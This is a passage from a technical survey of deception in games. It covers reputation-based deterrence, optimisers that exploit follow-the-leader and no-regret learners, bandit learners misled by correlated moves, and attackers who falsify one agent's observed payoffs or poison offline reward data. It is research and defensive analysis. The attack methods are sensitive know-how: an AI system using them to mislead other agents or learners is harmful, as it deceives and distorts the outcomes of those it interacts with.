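If everyone knows that the chain is ordinary, it cannot scare rivals off. It will share the last town because there are no more rivals to deter. Fighting in the second-to-last town cannot change what happens in the last one, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so every rival enters and the chain earns nothing.

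Now suppose there are ten towns and each rival begins by giving a probability of 0.1 to the chain being tough. Let p be this probability when n towns remain, including the current one. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, the rival stays out if p > (½)ⁿ. Since 0.1 is more than (½)⁴, the first seven rivals stay out, and an ordinary chain earns 14 from them without fighting. It would certainly fight any of the first six if they entered. It would fight the seventh with a probability of about 0.78, which is still enough to deter that rival. Even a probability of one in a thousand keeps rivals out while more than ten towns remain.

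Rivals begin to enter when three towns remain. An ordinary chain then fights with a probability of ⅓, so the overall probability of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.4. After a fight, Bayes' rule gives

P(tough | fight) = 0.1/0.4 = ¼.

If the chain shares the market, it must be ordinary, so the probability that it is tough falls to 0. Averaged over both outcomes, the probability is 0.4 × ¼ + 0.6 × 0 = 0.1, the same as before, as is always the case with Bayesian beliefs. An ordinary chain that fights makes its rivals overestimate the chance that it is tough, but a quarter of all the chains that fight at this stage really are tough.

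The rivals lose out even when their beliefs are correct. If they could all commit to entering every town, an ordinary chain would have no reason to fight. Each rival would earn 0.9 × ½ − 0.1 × ½ = 0.4 on average, whereas the first seven rivals in the equilibrium earn nothing. No single rival can achieve this, because the chain would fight a rival who entered alone in an early town.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar results independently. They trace Selten's puzzle to common knowledge of the chain's incentives, which would lead rivals to dismiss any number of past price wars as irrelevant. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that a reputation can work even if every rival knows the chain is ordinary, provided they are unsure whether the other rivals know it. Common knowledge would protect the rivals completely here, though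 it made no difference to the rug rumour in the earlier shop example.

### How much is a small doubt worth?

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, extended this idea to a broad class of games. One long-run player faces a series of opponents who each play once and have seen everything that happened before. Its *Stackelberg payoff* is the most it could get by committing to a single action and letting each opponent respond. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, writes this as

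u\* = max over a₁ of min over σ₂ ∈ BR(a₁) of u₁(a₁, σ₂),

where σ₂ is the opponent's strategy, and a\* is the action that achieves the maximum. Suppose opponents give a probability μ > 0 to the player being of a type that always plays a\*. The player's average payoff in every Nash equilibrium is then at least

δᵏ · u\* + (1 − δᵏ) · u_min,

where u_min is its lowest possible payoff. The discount factor δ is between 0 and 1 and measures patience, since a reward in the next round is worth δ times the same reward now. The number k doesn't depend on δ, so the bound approaches u\* as δ approaches 1.

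The earlier example of the couple choosing between opera and basketball shows why. Suppose a basketball fan meets a different opera-lover every week, and they choose where to go without consulting each other. An evening together is worth 2 to the one who prefers the venue and 1 to the other, and an evening apart is worth nothing. The opera-lover goes to the opera only if it thinks the chance that the fan will be at basketball is at most ⅔.

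Opera-lovers also think there is a small chance μ that the fan is a fanatic who always goes to basketball, even alone. Suppose an ordinary fan does the same. Whenever an opera-lover has gone to the opera, it must have expected the fan at basketball with a probability of at most ⅔. When later opera-lovers learn that the fan was there, Bayes' rule divides μ by that probability, so μ grows by a factor of at least 1.5. It never falls while the fan keeps going to basketball, and it cannot exceed 1. The number of evenings the fan spends alone is therefore at most

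k = ln μ / ln ⅔, rounded down.

An ordinary fan could always follow this plan, so it cannot earn less than this in any equilibrium.

| Initial probability of a fanatic | Most evenings spent alone | Guaranteed average payoff with δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5 | 1.90 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 1.79 |
| 1 in a million | 34 | 1.42 |

A prior of even one in a million guarantees a patient fan most of what a real commitment would earn. If the prior were zero, the fan would have no such guarantee, and the couple could settle on the opera every week.

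An ordinary fan can gain from imitating a fanatic even if the opera-lovers don't believe it is one. If every ordinary fan goes to basketball every week, going is no evidence of fanaticism, and the probability that the fan is a fanatic stays at its initial value. An opera-lover can be 99% sure that it is meeting an ordinary fan and still go to basketball, because it correctly predicts where the fan will be. By the definition of deception used here, the fan has not deceived anyone.

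A reputation only helps if the imitated behaviour is worth committing to. In the shop, a buyer with a reputation for choosing rugs would have to keep choosing them, and would earn nothing from the discounted lamps. Its best single commitment is to the lamp, which earns it 1, the same as honesty. It got 5 from the rug rumour by breaking the pattern. A 1985 model by Joel Sobel, which Crawford summarises, shows how a liar can time such a break. Listeners do not know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. Friends always tell the truth, and enemies also tell the truth until a lie is valuable enough to justify losing their reputation.

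The guarantee also depends on opponents seeing what the long-run player would have done. A customer who never buys from a shop cannot find out that its goods are excellent, so the shop may never earn a good reputation. Levine and Fudenberg therefore weaken their result for games in which the players do not move at the same time. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that a game may end before the long-run player has convinced anyone, for example if an attack on a currency brings down the central bank. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* reports that the guarantee is generally lower against one long-lived opponent than against a series of short-lived ones.

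### When deceivers and their victims evolve

In all these models, the share of credulous listeners or unusual types is fixed. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) lets this share change. Each member of a large population has preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication n, which reduces its payoff by kₙ, where k₁ is zero. Members meet at random to play a game, and types with higher payoffs after this reduction become more common.

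When a higher-level player meets a lower-level one, it deceives that player with some probability q. If it does, the deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim expect any action the deceiver chooses. The victim plays a best response to this false expectation. Without deception, the players see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

In almost all games, a stable population must play the outcome with the highest total payoff. The ability to deceive limits which of these outcomes can last. Heller and Mohlin define the effective cost of deception as the lowest value, over all higher levels, of

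kₙ / (probability that level n deceives level 1).

If players can punish those whose preferences they dislike, the best outcome is stable exactly when no one could gain more than this cost by departing from it.

Suppose two cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma earn 3 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 4, a gain of 1. If being at level 2 lowers a player's payoff by 0.3 and lets it deceive half the time, a deceiver among cooperators earns 3 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.2 and spreads. If level 2 lowers the payoff by 0.6, the deceiver earns 2.9 and dies out, provided that higher levels do no better. In the stable population, everyone cooperates at level 1, and nobody gives up payoff for the ability to deceive or to resist deception. If the reduction for deceivers is too small, there is no stable population, and Heller and Mohlin suspect that honest and deceptive periods may alternate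 forever.

Rock-paper-scissors is an exception in which deceivers and victims can coexist. Suppose one player in a hundred is at level 1 and the rest are at level 2. Level-2 players always deceive level-1 players, but their sophistication lowers their payoff by 1 per game, and level 3 would lower it by more than 2. Level-1 players lose 1 in nearly every game. Level-2 players mostly meet each other and break even before the deduction for sophistication. Both types average −0.99, although everyone would get 0 if nobody could deceive.

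Stable cooperation depends on players seeing each other's preferences whenever deception fails. If they sometimes fail to see them even then, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is unstable, no matter how much payoff players give up to deceive.

The victims in this model also cannot discount what they hear. A successful deceiver can make them expect an action that nobody in the population ever plays. Heller and Mohlin defend this assumption by arguing that every deceiver tells a different story, so a victim never hears enough similar stories to learn how often they are false. If reports are similar enough to compare, a listener can learn how reliable they are, and a false statement like the rug rumour stops working unless enough other listeners still believe it. Imitation is harder to counter. A lamp buyer that always behaves as if it had a better offer elsewhere can keep profiting as long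 as shopkeepers cannot rule out that some buyers really have one.

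## How can an agent exploit a learner's forecasts of its play?

The rug rumour has no effect on a shopkeeper who only counts a buyer's past choices and expects more of the same. But the buyer controls what it chooses, and can use its choices to mislead the shopkeeper about what it will do next, rather than about its rewards.

Ahmadi and colleagues call such a victim a *count-based learner*. Its strategy depends only on how many times the other player has taken each action, and not on the order. The best-known example is *follow-the-leader*, which plays the action that would have earned the most against the whole record:

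b = argmax_b Σ_i c_i · u_L(i, b),

where c_i is the number of times the other player has taken action i, and u_L is the learner's payoff. This is the ideal rule if the other player draws every action at random from the same fixed mix.

Researchers call the other player the *optimiser*. It knows the learner's rule and plans its whole sequence of actions in advance. Ahmadi and colleagues measure what it gains by the *deception bonus*:

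bonus = max over a₁, …, a_T of Σ_t u_O(a_t, b_t) − T · V.

T is the number of rounds, u_O is the optimiser's payoff, and b_t is the learner's response to the record before round t. V is the optimiser's Stackelberg payoff per round, which here means its payoff from the best mixed strategy it could announce openly.

### Catching the learner every second round

One of their games fits the shop if the shopkeeper can either overcharge for one item and sell the other at a loss, or charge a fair price for both. The shopkeeper's payoff comes first, and δ is small enough that it adds up to less than 1 over the whole game.

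| | Buyer takes the lamp | Buyer takes the rug |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharge for the lamp | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Overcharge for the rug | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Fair prices | δ, 0 | δ, 0 |

If the buyer announces a mixed strategy, it can't earn more than 0. The shopkeeper overcharges for whichever item the buyer is more likely to choose, and charges fair prices if the two are equally likely.

Suppose the buyer instead alternates, starting with the rug, and the shopkeeper follows the leader, picking the option listed first if there is a tie. Each option's score is what it would have earned so far.

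| Round | Scores: lamp, rug, fair | Shopkeeper's choice | Buyer takes | Buyer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | Overcharge for the lamp | Rug | 1 |
| 2 | −1, 1, δ | Overcharge for the rug | Lamp | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 2δ | Fair prices | Rug | 0 |
| 4 | −1, 1, 3δ | Overcharge for the rug | Lamp | 1 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 4δ | Fair prices | Rug | 0 |

The last two rows then repeat. Over 100 rounds the buyer earns 51 points, or about half a point per round, and the deception bonus is also 51. No other sequence does better. After the first round, the buyer can win only by taking the item it has taken less often, which brings the counts closer together. Once the counts are equal, it has to earn nothing for a round to make them unequal again.

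The shopkeeper's records are accurate throughout. After 99 rounds they show 50 rugs and 49 lamps, so the shopkeeper expects a rug next with a probability of just over ½, even though the buyer is certain to take a lamp. The shopkeeper wrongly assumes that the order of the purchases carries no information. A shopkeeper who looked at the order would see that the buyer strictly alternates between rugs and lamps.

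### When there is nothing to gain

Some games have no deception bonus. In Ahmadi and colleagues' example, the optimiser would earn 10 if it could get the learner to play its second action. But the learner always earns 1 from its first action and 0 from its second, so the first is dominant, and no record of the optimiser's past play can make the second look better. The optimiser can therefore earn at most 1 per round, which it could also earn without deception.

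An agent can gain by planning ahead without deceiving the learner. In another of their games, an optimiser that always takes the best immediate payoff earns 1 per round. An optimiser that plans ahead can give up its payoff in every other round to earn a large amount B in the rounds between. However, it could earn almost as much by announcing that it will choose between its two actions nearly at random, so hardly any of this gain is a deception bonus.

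A deception can also take a long time to set up. Ahmadi and colleagues construct a game where the optimiser has five actions and the learner makes its one harmful mistake only when several scores return to zero at the same time. The scores change by different prime numbers, so this takes at least 12,901 rounds.

### Finding the best sequence

With two actions and 100 rounds, the optimiser has about 10³⁰ possible sequences. But a count-based learner responds in the same way to all sequences with the same counts, so the optimiser only has to find the best way of reaching each set of counts c:

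W(c) = max_i [W(c − e_i) + u_O(i, f(c − e_i))],

where f is the learner's rule and c − e_i is the record before the latest action, i. This takes only 5,151 table entries in the example. With ten actions it would take about 47 trillion, so the method suits only small games.

Ahmadi and colleagues give a faster method for use against learners that remember only the last m rounds. It guarantees the optimiser at least half of the best possible payoff, provided its payoffs are never negative. The optimiser spends m rounds filling the learner's memory with a useful record, then exploits that record over the next m. A version of this method works in long games even if the optimiser knows only that the learner uses one of several rules. It treats each rule's best sequence as an option with an unknown payoff, and shifts towards the sequences that yield the highest payoffs. This version assumes that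 the optimiser has a neutral action it can use to clear the learner's memory.

If the learner remembers everything and the game is large, finding the best sequence of actions is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose payoff is within any constant factor of the best. In the proof, each of the optimiser's actions sets a variable in a logic puzzle to true or false, and the learner makes a mistake with a huge loss only if the settings solve the puzzle. The proof needs very large payoffs, and Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether the problem is also hard in zero-sum games with small whole-number payoffs.

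In random games with payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and 500 trials per setting, the average bonus against follow-the-leader was much larger in zero-sum games than in general-sum ones, where it was consistently low. In zero-sum games it also rose with the number of actions. In both kinds of game it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so the learner did not become harder to fool with experience.

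### Learners with no regret

Follow-the-leader is an easy target because the optimiser can predict its exact choice. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that every deterministic rule has this weakness. The usual standard for a better rule is *regret*, the difference between what the best single action would have earned in hindsight and what the learner did earn:

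regret = max_b Σ_t u_L(a_t, b) − Σ_t u_L(a_t, b_t).

For a no-regret learner, this total grows more slowly than T against any opponent, so the learner's regret per round approaches zero. The shopkeeper above lost 51 in 100 rounds, while any fixed pricing policy would have at least broken even, so the shopkeeper's regret was about 51.

The standard remedy is to randomise. *Multiplicative weights*, also called Hedge, plays each action with a probability proportional to exp(η × its score), where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, a one- or two-point difference in scores barely changes the shopkeeper's behaviour, and the alternating buyer earns about 3.3 in 100 rounds instead of 51. Hartline's bound implies that a shopkeeper with a well-chosen η has an expected regret of at most 0.042 per round over 10,000 rounds. Since the buyer gains only what the shopkeeper loses, the buyer can't earn more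 than that.

The same argument works in every zero-sum game, so the steady gains in Ahmadi and colleagues' random zero-sum games would not last against a no-regret learner. A smaller gain can remain. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) uses the example of a penalty taker facing a goalkeeper who learns from past kicks. Under suitable conditions, the kicker's total advantage can still grow in proportion to the square root of the number of kicks, even if the goalkeeper's information is noisy. An advantage of 100 goals in 10,000 kicks would fit that rate, or only one goal per hundred kicks.

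### Beating an honest commitment

Outside zero-sum games, a no-regret learner can lose much more. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that, under mild conditions, the optimiser can always get close to its Stackelberg payoff by playing its best announced mix every round until the learner adapts. The paper also gives a game in which the optimiser can do better than its Stackelberg payoff. The optimiser chooses the row, and its payoff comes first. 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

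| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the optimiser announces that it will play Bottom with probability above ½, the learner plays Mid. If the optimiser announces that it will play Top with probability at least ½, it can't earn more than 0. Its Stackelberg payoff is therefore 0.

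Suppose it plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that favours whichever action has the highest total so far:

| Rounds | Optimiser plays | Learner plays | Totals for Left, Mid and Right at the end | Optimiser earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

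In the last 450 rounds, the learner's best response is Mid. But the losses Mid would have made in the first half still count against it, and they cancel out only when the game ends. With a smaller number in place of 0.1, the optimiser's average payoff approaches 1 per round in a long game.

The learner also ends with no regret, because it earned a total of 0 and no single action would have earned more over the 1,000 rounds. A learner can therefore be badly misled and still have low regret.

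The schedule works against every *mean-based* learner. Such a learner plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total payoff so far is more than γT below another's, where γ shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds T grows. Multiplicative weights and several other common no-regret rules are mean-based. Hartline describes a related 2018 result by Mark Braverman and colleagues, who showed that a seller can extract the full value of repeated sales from a mean-based buyer.

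### Why swap regret protects a learner

A learner can defend itself by meeting a stricter standard. *Swap regret* compares its payoff with what it would have earned by replacing each action with another wherever it had played it:

swap regret = max_π Σ_t [u_L(a_t, π(b_t)) − u_L(a_t, b_t)],

where π is a rule such as "play Mid whenever you played Right". In the example, that rule would have earned the learner another 450, so its swap regret is 450 although its ordinary regret is 0.

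Low swap regret protects the learner, as we can see by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, for example, Right must be close to a best response to the optimiser's average play in those rounds. The optimiser could have announced that average and received much the same response, so it can't earn much more than its Stackelberg payoff in any group, or in the game as a whole.

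In practice, a learner with low swap regret keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it plays each action. When it switches to Right in round 551, the record for Right soon shows that Mid is better, and losses from earlier rounds don't affect that comparison. Deng and colleagues show that no-regret learners with only two actions always have low swap regret, so they have the same protection.

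In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove that low swap regret is also necessary. If a learner's swap regret can reach R, then in some game an optimiser earns R/2 more than its total Stackelberg payoff. They also show that when the learner has private information, such as a buyer's valuation of an item, keeping swap regret low for each valuation separately isn't enough. In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) define a stronger measure, profile swap regret, that identifies exactly which learners are safe in such games and in games with several moves. They also give efficient learning rules that keep it low.

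### Limits of the protection

The protection can take a long time to work. In an example from Hartline, the optimiser earns 1 if it plays Up while the learner plays Left, and otherwise nothing. The learner earns nothing from Left and a small amount, say 0.01, from Right when the optimiser plays Up. The optimiser's Stackelberg payoff is 0. Yet if the optimiser always plays Up and the learner still plays Left half the time, the optimiser earns ½ per round while the learner's swap regret is only 0.005 per round. Mansour and colleagues cite a learning rule whose swap regret over T rounds with N actions grows no faster than √(TN log N). Ignoring constants, with two actions this guarantees swap regret of at most 0.005 per round only after about 55,000 rounds.

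The cap limits the optimiser's payoff but doesn't guarantee the learner a good one. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that when two players both use no-swap-regret rules, at least one of them could earn substantially more by committing to its Stackelberg strategy, in almost every game without an equilibrium in non-random strategies. A learner that is safe from manipulation can also be easier for an optimiser to study. The paper gives games in which an optimiser that doesn't know the learner's payoffs can quickly work out its best commitment against any no-swap-regret learner, but needs exponentially many rounds against a certain mean-based one.

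Brown and colleagues calculate how much an optimiser could gain from the most exploitable no-regret learner in any given game. The optimiser sometimes gains less against common mean-based learners, because they hardly ever play dominated actions. However, *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) cites a proof that in some contract settings, both the learner and the optimiser earn more if the learner uses a manipulable rule.

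### How hard is it to exploit a learner fully?

Deng and colleagues' schedule is easy to find because their game is small. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) gave the first hardness result for general games, for an optimiser playing against a follow-the-leader learner. It proves that deciding whether the optimiser can earn T or only T − 1 is NP-hard. This left open whether a fast method could earn nearly the maximum.

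*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) shows that, unless P = NP, every fast method for choosing actions against a multiplicative-weights learner falls short of the best sequence by at least a fixed amount per round in some games. The proof builds a version of the travelling salesman problem into the game. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to a broad class of mean-based learners and shows that letting the optimiser randomise doesn't help.

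The optimiser's problem is much easier in zero-sum games if the learner has no regret. The optimiser can play a best response to the learner's current probabilities in each round. It then earns at least the value of the game, and the learner's regret limits how much more any other sequence of actions could earn.

These results do little to protect a learner, because they concern the *best* exploitation in the hardest games, and a deceiver only needs a profitable one. The 2025 paper lists fast methods for several special cases, including learners that use multiplicative weights in games with two actions per player, and learners with short memories.

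### Would knowing the optimiser's rewards help?

The learners in this section know their own payoffs and misjudge only the optimiser's future play. If they also knew the optimiser's rewards, they could sometimes correct their forecasts. In Deng and colleagues' game, Top never earns the optimiser more than Bottom, and it earns less if the learner plays Right. A learner who knew this could suspect that the optimiser was playing 500 rounds of Top to prepare for something else. If the learner expected Bottom and played Mid, then each round it would earn 1 and the optimiser would lose 2.

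But a learner that relies on the optimiser's rewards can be misled by lies about them. Suppose the optimiser claims to be indifferent between all outcomes, and the learner reasons like McMahan and colleagues' rational victim. The learner then treats every mix of Top and Bottom as possible. It could lose 1 by playing Left or Mid, so it plays Right, which guarantees 0. The optimiser plays Bottom and earns 2 immediately, without first playing 500 rounds to build a misleading record.

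A learner can also be unsure of the optimiser's rewards and assign probabilities to them. A learning rule is *Pareto-optimal* if no other rule does better against some optimisers without doing worse against others. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) describes these as exactly the rules that are best to commit to under some probability distribution over the optimiser's rewards. The choice of learning rule can therefore depend on a belief about rewards, even if the rule itself only counts actions. An optimiser that can influence that belief may be able to influence which rule it faces.

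## How can a learner be misled about its own rewards?

Unlike the learners in the previous section, many reinforcement learning agents have to estimate their own rewards from the payoffs they see. A deceiver can distort these estimates just by how it plays. With more access, it can falsify the payoffs one agent observes or edit the records agents learn from.

### Learning from payoffs alone

Suppose two traders sell lamps at the same market. Each morning, trader 1 chooses a quantity x₁ and trader 2 a quantity x₂, in hundreds of lamps. The price is 1 − (x₁ + x₂)/2, and each trader's profit is its quantity times the price. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* uses costs instead of profits, so the signs are reversed:

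J₁ = x₁²/2 − x₁ + x₁x₂/2
J₂ = x₂²/2 − x₂ + x₁x₂/2.

Each trader earns the most by bringing 1 minus half of what the other brings. In the only equilibrium, each trader brings ⅔ and earns about 0.222.

The traders don't know these formulas. Trader 1 has a planned quantity x₁, but each day it tosses a coin and brings slightly more or slightly less. It brings x₁ + δμ, where δ is a small fixed amount and μ is 1 or −1. It then sees its cost and changes its plan:

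new x₁ = x₁ − η · (J₁/δ) · μ,

where the step size η shrinks over time. One day's result says very little, but the average of (J₁/δ) · μ over the two sides of the coin is

[J₁(x₁ + δ) − J₁(x₁ − δ)] / 2δ.

This is the slope of the cost curve, so on average the trader moves towards lower costs. Researchers call this *bandit* learning, after slot machines, because the learner sees only the payoff from the action it took. If both traders learn this way and their coin flips are independent, they end up close to the equilibrium.

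### Moving in step with the victim's experiments

Now suppose trader 2 finds out each morning which way trader 1's coin fell, before choosing its own quantity. If trader 1 brings 0.1 more than planned, trader 2 brings 0.05 more, and if trader 1 brings 0.1 less, trader 2 brings 0.05 less. Starting from the true equilibrium, trader 1 sees these profits:

| | Trader 1 brings 0.1 more | Trader 1 brings 0.1 less |
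|---|---|---|
| Trader 2 doesn't react | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| Trader 2 moves in step | 0.198 | 0.231 |

In the first row, trader 1 correctly concludes that it should keep its plan. In the second, it concludes that it should bring less. The profits are real, but part of the difference between them comes from trader 2's choice.

In the general model, the deceiver receives a signal Θ = Λμ + w, where Λ is a random scaling factor and w is noise. It adds cδΘ to its own action, where c is a number it chooses. The victim's average estimate of its slope is then

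∂J₁/∂x₁ + cΓ · ∂J₁/∂x₂ + a small error,

where Γ is the average of Λ. The small error disappears as δ shrinks, but the middle term, which is the bias, does not. The deceiver doesn't need a reliable signal for this. If it guesses the coin correctly three times out of four, Γ is ¾ − ¼ = ½, and it can make up for the wrong guesses by doubling c.

In the market, the coupling cΓ is 0.5. Trader 1 stops adjusting when its estimated slope is zero:

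x₁ − 1 + x₂/2 + 0.5 · x₁/2 = 0.

Trader 2 still estimates its own slope correctly, so it settles at x₂ = 1 − x₁/2. The two equations give what the paper calls a *deceptive Nash equilibrium*:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Victim's cost J₁ | Deceiver's cost J₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equilibrium | 0.667 | 0.667 | −0.222 | −0.222 |
| With coupling of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.188 | −0.281 |

Trader 1 could now earn more by bringing 0.625, but its experiments show no benefit from any change. Trader 2 does better than it could by openly committing to a quantity. Its best commitment would be to bring 1, for a cost of −0.25. Moving in step makes trader 2 stray from its own best quantity, but with δ = 0.1 it loses less than 0.004 a day on average from this, compared with a gain of 0.059.

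The proof that play settles at this point assumes that the game is *strongly monotone*. Roughly, this means that when the players are away from equilibrium, their adjustments pull them back with at least some minimum strength γ. Coupling can weaken this pull. Convergence is guaranteed if

γ − |c| · L · |Γ| > 0,

where L limits how quickly ∂J₁/∂x₂ can change as the players change their actions. In the market, γ and L are both 0.5, so the left side is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows at the same rate as without deception, so unusually slow learning would not give the deceiver away.

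In some games, the deceiver has nothing to gain. If its actions don't affect the victim's payoff near the equilibrium, the bias is zero. If the victim's actions don't affect the deceiver's payoff there, a small shift in the victim's behaviour doesn't help. Otherwise, the deceiver can choose the direction of the shift through the sign of c. To get trader 1 to bring more lamps, for example, a deceiver would move against trader 1's experiments instead of with them.

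The paper also simulates two players who divide their demand between two shared resources. The deceiver received a noisy signal in 75% of rounds. Averaged over 300 runs, play settled near the deceptive equilibrium, where the deceiver's cost is about −9.3 instead of −8.1.

Earlier versions of this attack needed more precise information about how the victim explores. In *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2024), the victims explore by varying their actions in regular waves, so a deceiver that knows the frequency can reproduce the whole pattern. *Stochastic Real-Time Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with Quadratic Payoffs* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2025) extended the attack to random exploration, but the deceiver has to measure the victim's random changes exactly and in real time. The newer attack needs only a signal correlated with those changes.

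A victim can defend itself by breaking that correlation. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* tests three ways to do this:

- The deceiver's information arrives one round late, when the victim has already moved on to a new random change.
- After the leak, the victim secretly reverses its change with a probability of ½.
- After the leak, the victim draws a new random change.

In the simulations, each of these brought play back close to the true equilibrium. The second and third work only if the leak comes before the victim's final choice. They would not help if trader 2 watched trader 1 load its cart, because trader 2 would see the actual quantity. Trader 1 would then have to load the cart too late for trader 2 to react.

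### Baiting one option and then spoiling it

Other learners choose from a short list of options and keep an average payoff for each. A common rule, UCB (short for "upper confidence bound"), picks the option with the highest

average payoff so far + c · √(ln t / N),

where t is the round, N is how often the learner has tried the option, and c sets how much it explores. The second term is a bonus for options that the learner has seldom tried.

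In *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026) show how a leader can exploit this rule without seeing the learner's experiments in advance. Suppose a shopkeeper first sets prices that make lamps worth 0.9 to a buyer and rugs worth 0.1. The buyer tries each once and then keeps buying lamps. After ten lamps, the shopkeeper changes the prices so that lamps are worth 0.4 and rugs 0.8. The buyer's average for lamps falls towards 0.4, but its average for rugs is still 0.1. With c = 0.1, the buyer doesn't try another rug for about 10,000 rounds. With the standard value of √2, it would retry rugs every few rounds and soon discover the change.

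The leader comes out ahead if

Δ · (L\* − V) > τ · (V − H),

where τ is the number of rounds before the switch and Δ is the number of rounds for which the learner stays trapped. L\* is the leader's payoff per round during the trap, V is its Stackelberg payoff, and H is the lowest payoff it could get per round while setting the bait. The main theorem assumes that the leader knows both players' payoffs and can see the learner's running averages.

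The simulations suggest that few games meet this condition by chance. In random games with ten actions per player, the leader did worse on average than with its Stackelberg strategy, and in security games it gained only a little. Kocabay and colleagues also built a game that meets the conditions of their theorem. In that game, the leader gained about 55,000 over 200,000 rounds, provided it returned to its Stackelberg strategy as soon as the learner escaped. A learner that checked for sudden changes in its payoffs escaped after three rounds, and the leader ended up 527 behind. EXP3, a randomised rule designed for hostile environments, also escaped quickly, but its continued exploration still let the leader gain about 83,000 on average, though this varied widely between runs.

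### Falsifying what one agent observes

An attacker can mislead a learner without playing the game, by changing the payoffs the learner sees. In *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) study an attacker that changes the payoffs seen by only one agent in a strongly monotone game. The other agents see their real payoffs, but they adapt to that agent's behaviour, so the game moves to a different equilibrium.

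In the lamp market, let u be trader 1's true profit, and let b be its best quantity given what trader 2 brings. The attacker picks a shift d and shows trader 1 the false profit

ũ(x₁, x₂) = u(x₁ + d, x₂) − [u(b, x₂) − u(b − d, x₂)].

The first term moves the peak of the profit curve, so that the best quantity appears to be b − d. The term in brackets lowers the curve until the false profit at this new peak equals the true profit there. In this market, the amount of falsification works out as

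ũ − u = d · (b − d − x₁).

With d = 0.125, the traders again end up at quantities of 0.5 and 0.75. At the true equilibrium, trader 1 sees a profit of 0.207 instead of 0.222. Once trader 1 has settled at 0.5, the profits it sees for that quantity are completely accurate.

The attack needs less falsification over time because the attacker has to change only the slope of the curve. As trader 1 becomes more confident, it experiments with smaller changes, and over such short distances even a steep false slope changes the profit little. Yao and colleagues prove that the total falsification therefore grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. If the learners' average squared distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as t^(−2α), the total needed is at most on the order of T^(1 − 2α/3).

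| Learning algorithm | α | Total falsification | Average per round over a million rounds, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-SCB (faster) | 1/4 | T^(5/6) | 0.10 |
| MAMD (slower) | 1/6 | T^(8/9) | 0.22 |

Misleading a faster learner takes less falsification because it sooner stops trying actions far from the false optimum. Its designer can make it more robust by changing how quickly its step size shrinks. If the designer knows that the total falsification over T rounds will be at most on the order of T^ρ, for some ρ below 1, MD-SCB can still reach the true equilibrium, but its guaranteed squared error shrinks only as T^(−2(1 − ρ)/3). This guarantee has little practical value against a persistent attacker. With ρ = 0.9, cutting the guaranteed error to a tenth takes 10¹⁵ times as many rounds, compared with a hundred times as many without an attack.

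At its fastest setting, MD-SCB withstands any total below the order of T^(3/4), while the known attack needs T^(5/6). Nobody knows whether MD-SCB withstands totals in between. For MAMD, experiments suggest that slower settings make the equilibrium harder to shift, but the theory doesn't show this.

The experiments used markets with 10, 50 and 100 firms and 20 simulations per setting. Under attack, the firms settled at a point away from the true equilibrium in every market size. Total falsification grew more slowly than time, and the attacker needed less of it against faster learners.

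In one experiment with ten firms, the attacker made a firm's best output look 10 units higher than it was. The simulations showed that this lowered total welfare. The game's equations also show who loses:

| | Output of the misled firm | Output of each other firm | Profit of the misled firm | Profit of each other firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equilibrium | 16.4 | 16.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Shifted equilibrium | 34.5 | 14.5 | 25.1 | 10.6 |

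The misled firm's profit nearly doubles because its excessive output forces the other firms to produce less. An attacker could therefore use this method to help the agent it deceives, at the expense of agents whose observations it does not alter.

The attacker must know the victim's whole reward function and must see each action before falsifying the payoff. It doesn't need to know the other agents' payoffs. If it can falsify every agent's observations, it can move the market's equilibrium in any direction.

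### Poisoning the training data

In offline learning, agents estimate the game from a fixed set of records instead of running their own experiments. Each record contains a state, a joint action and the resulting rewards. An attacker that can edit these rewards can choose what the agents learn.

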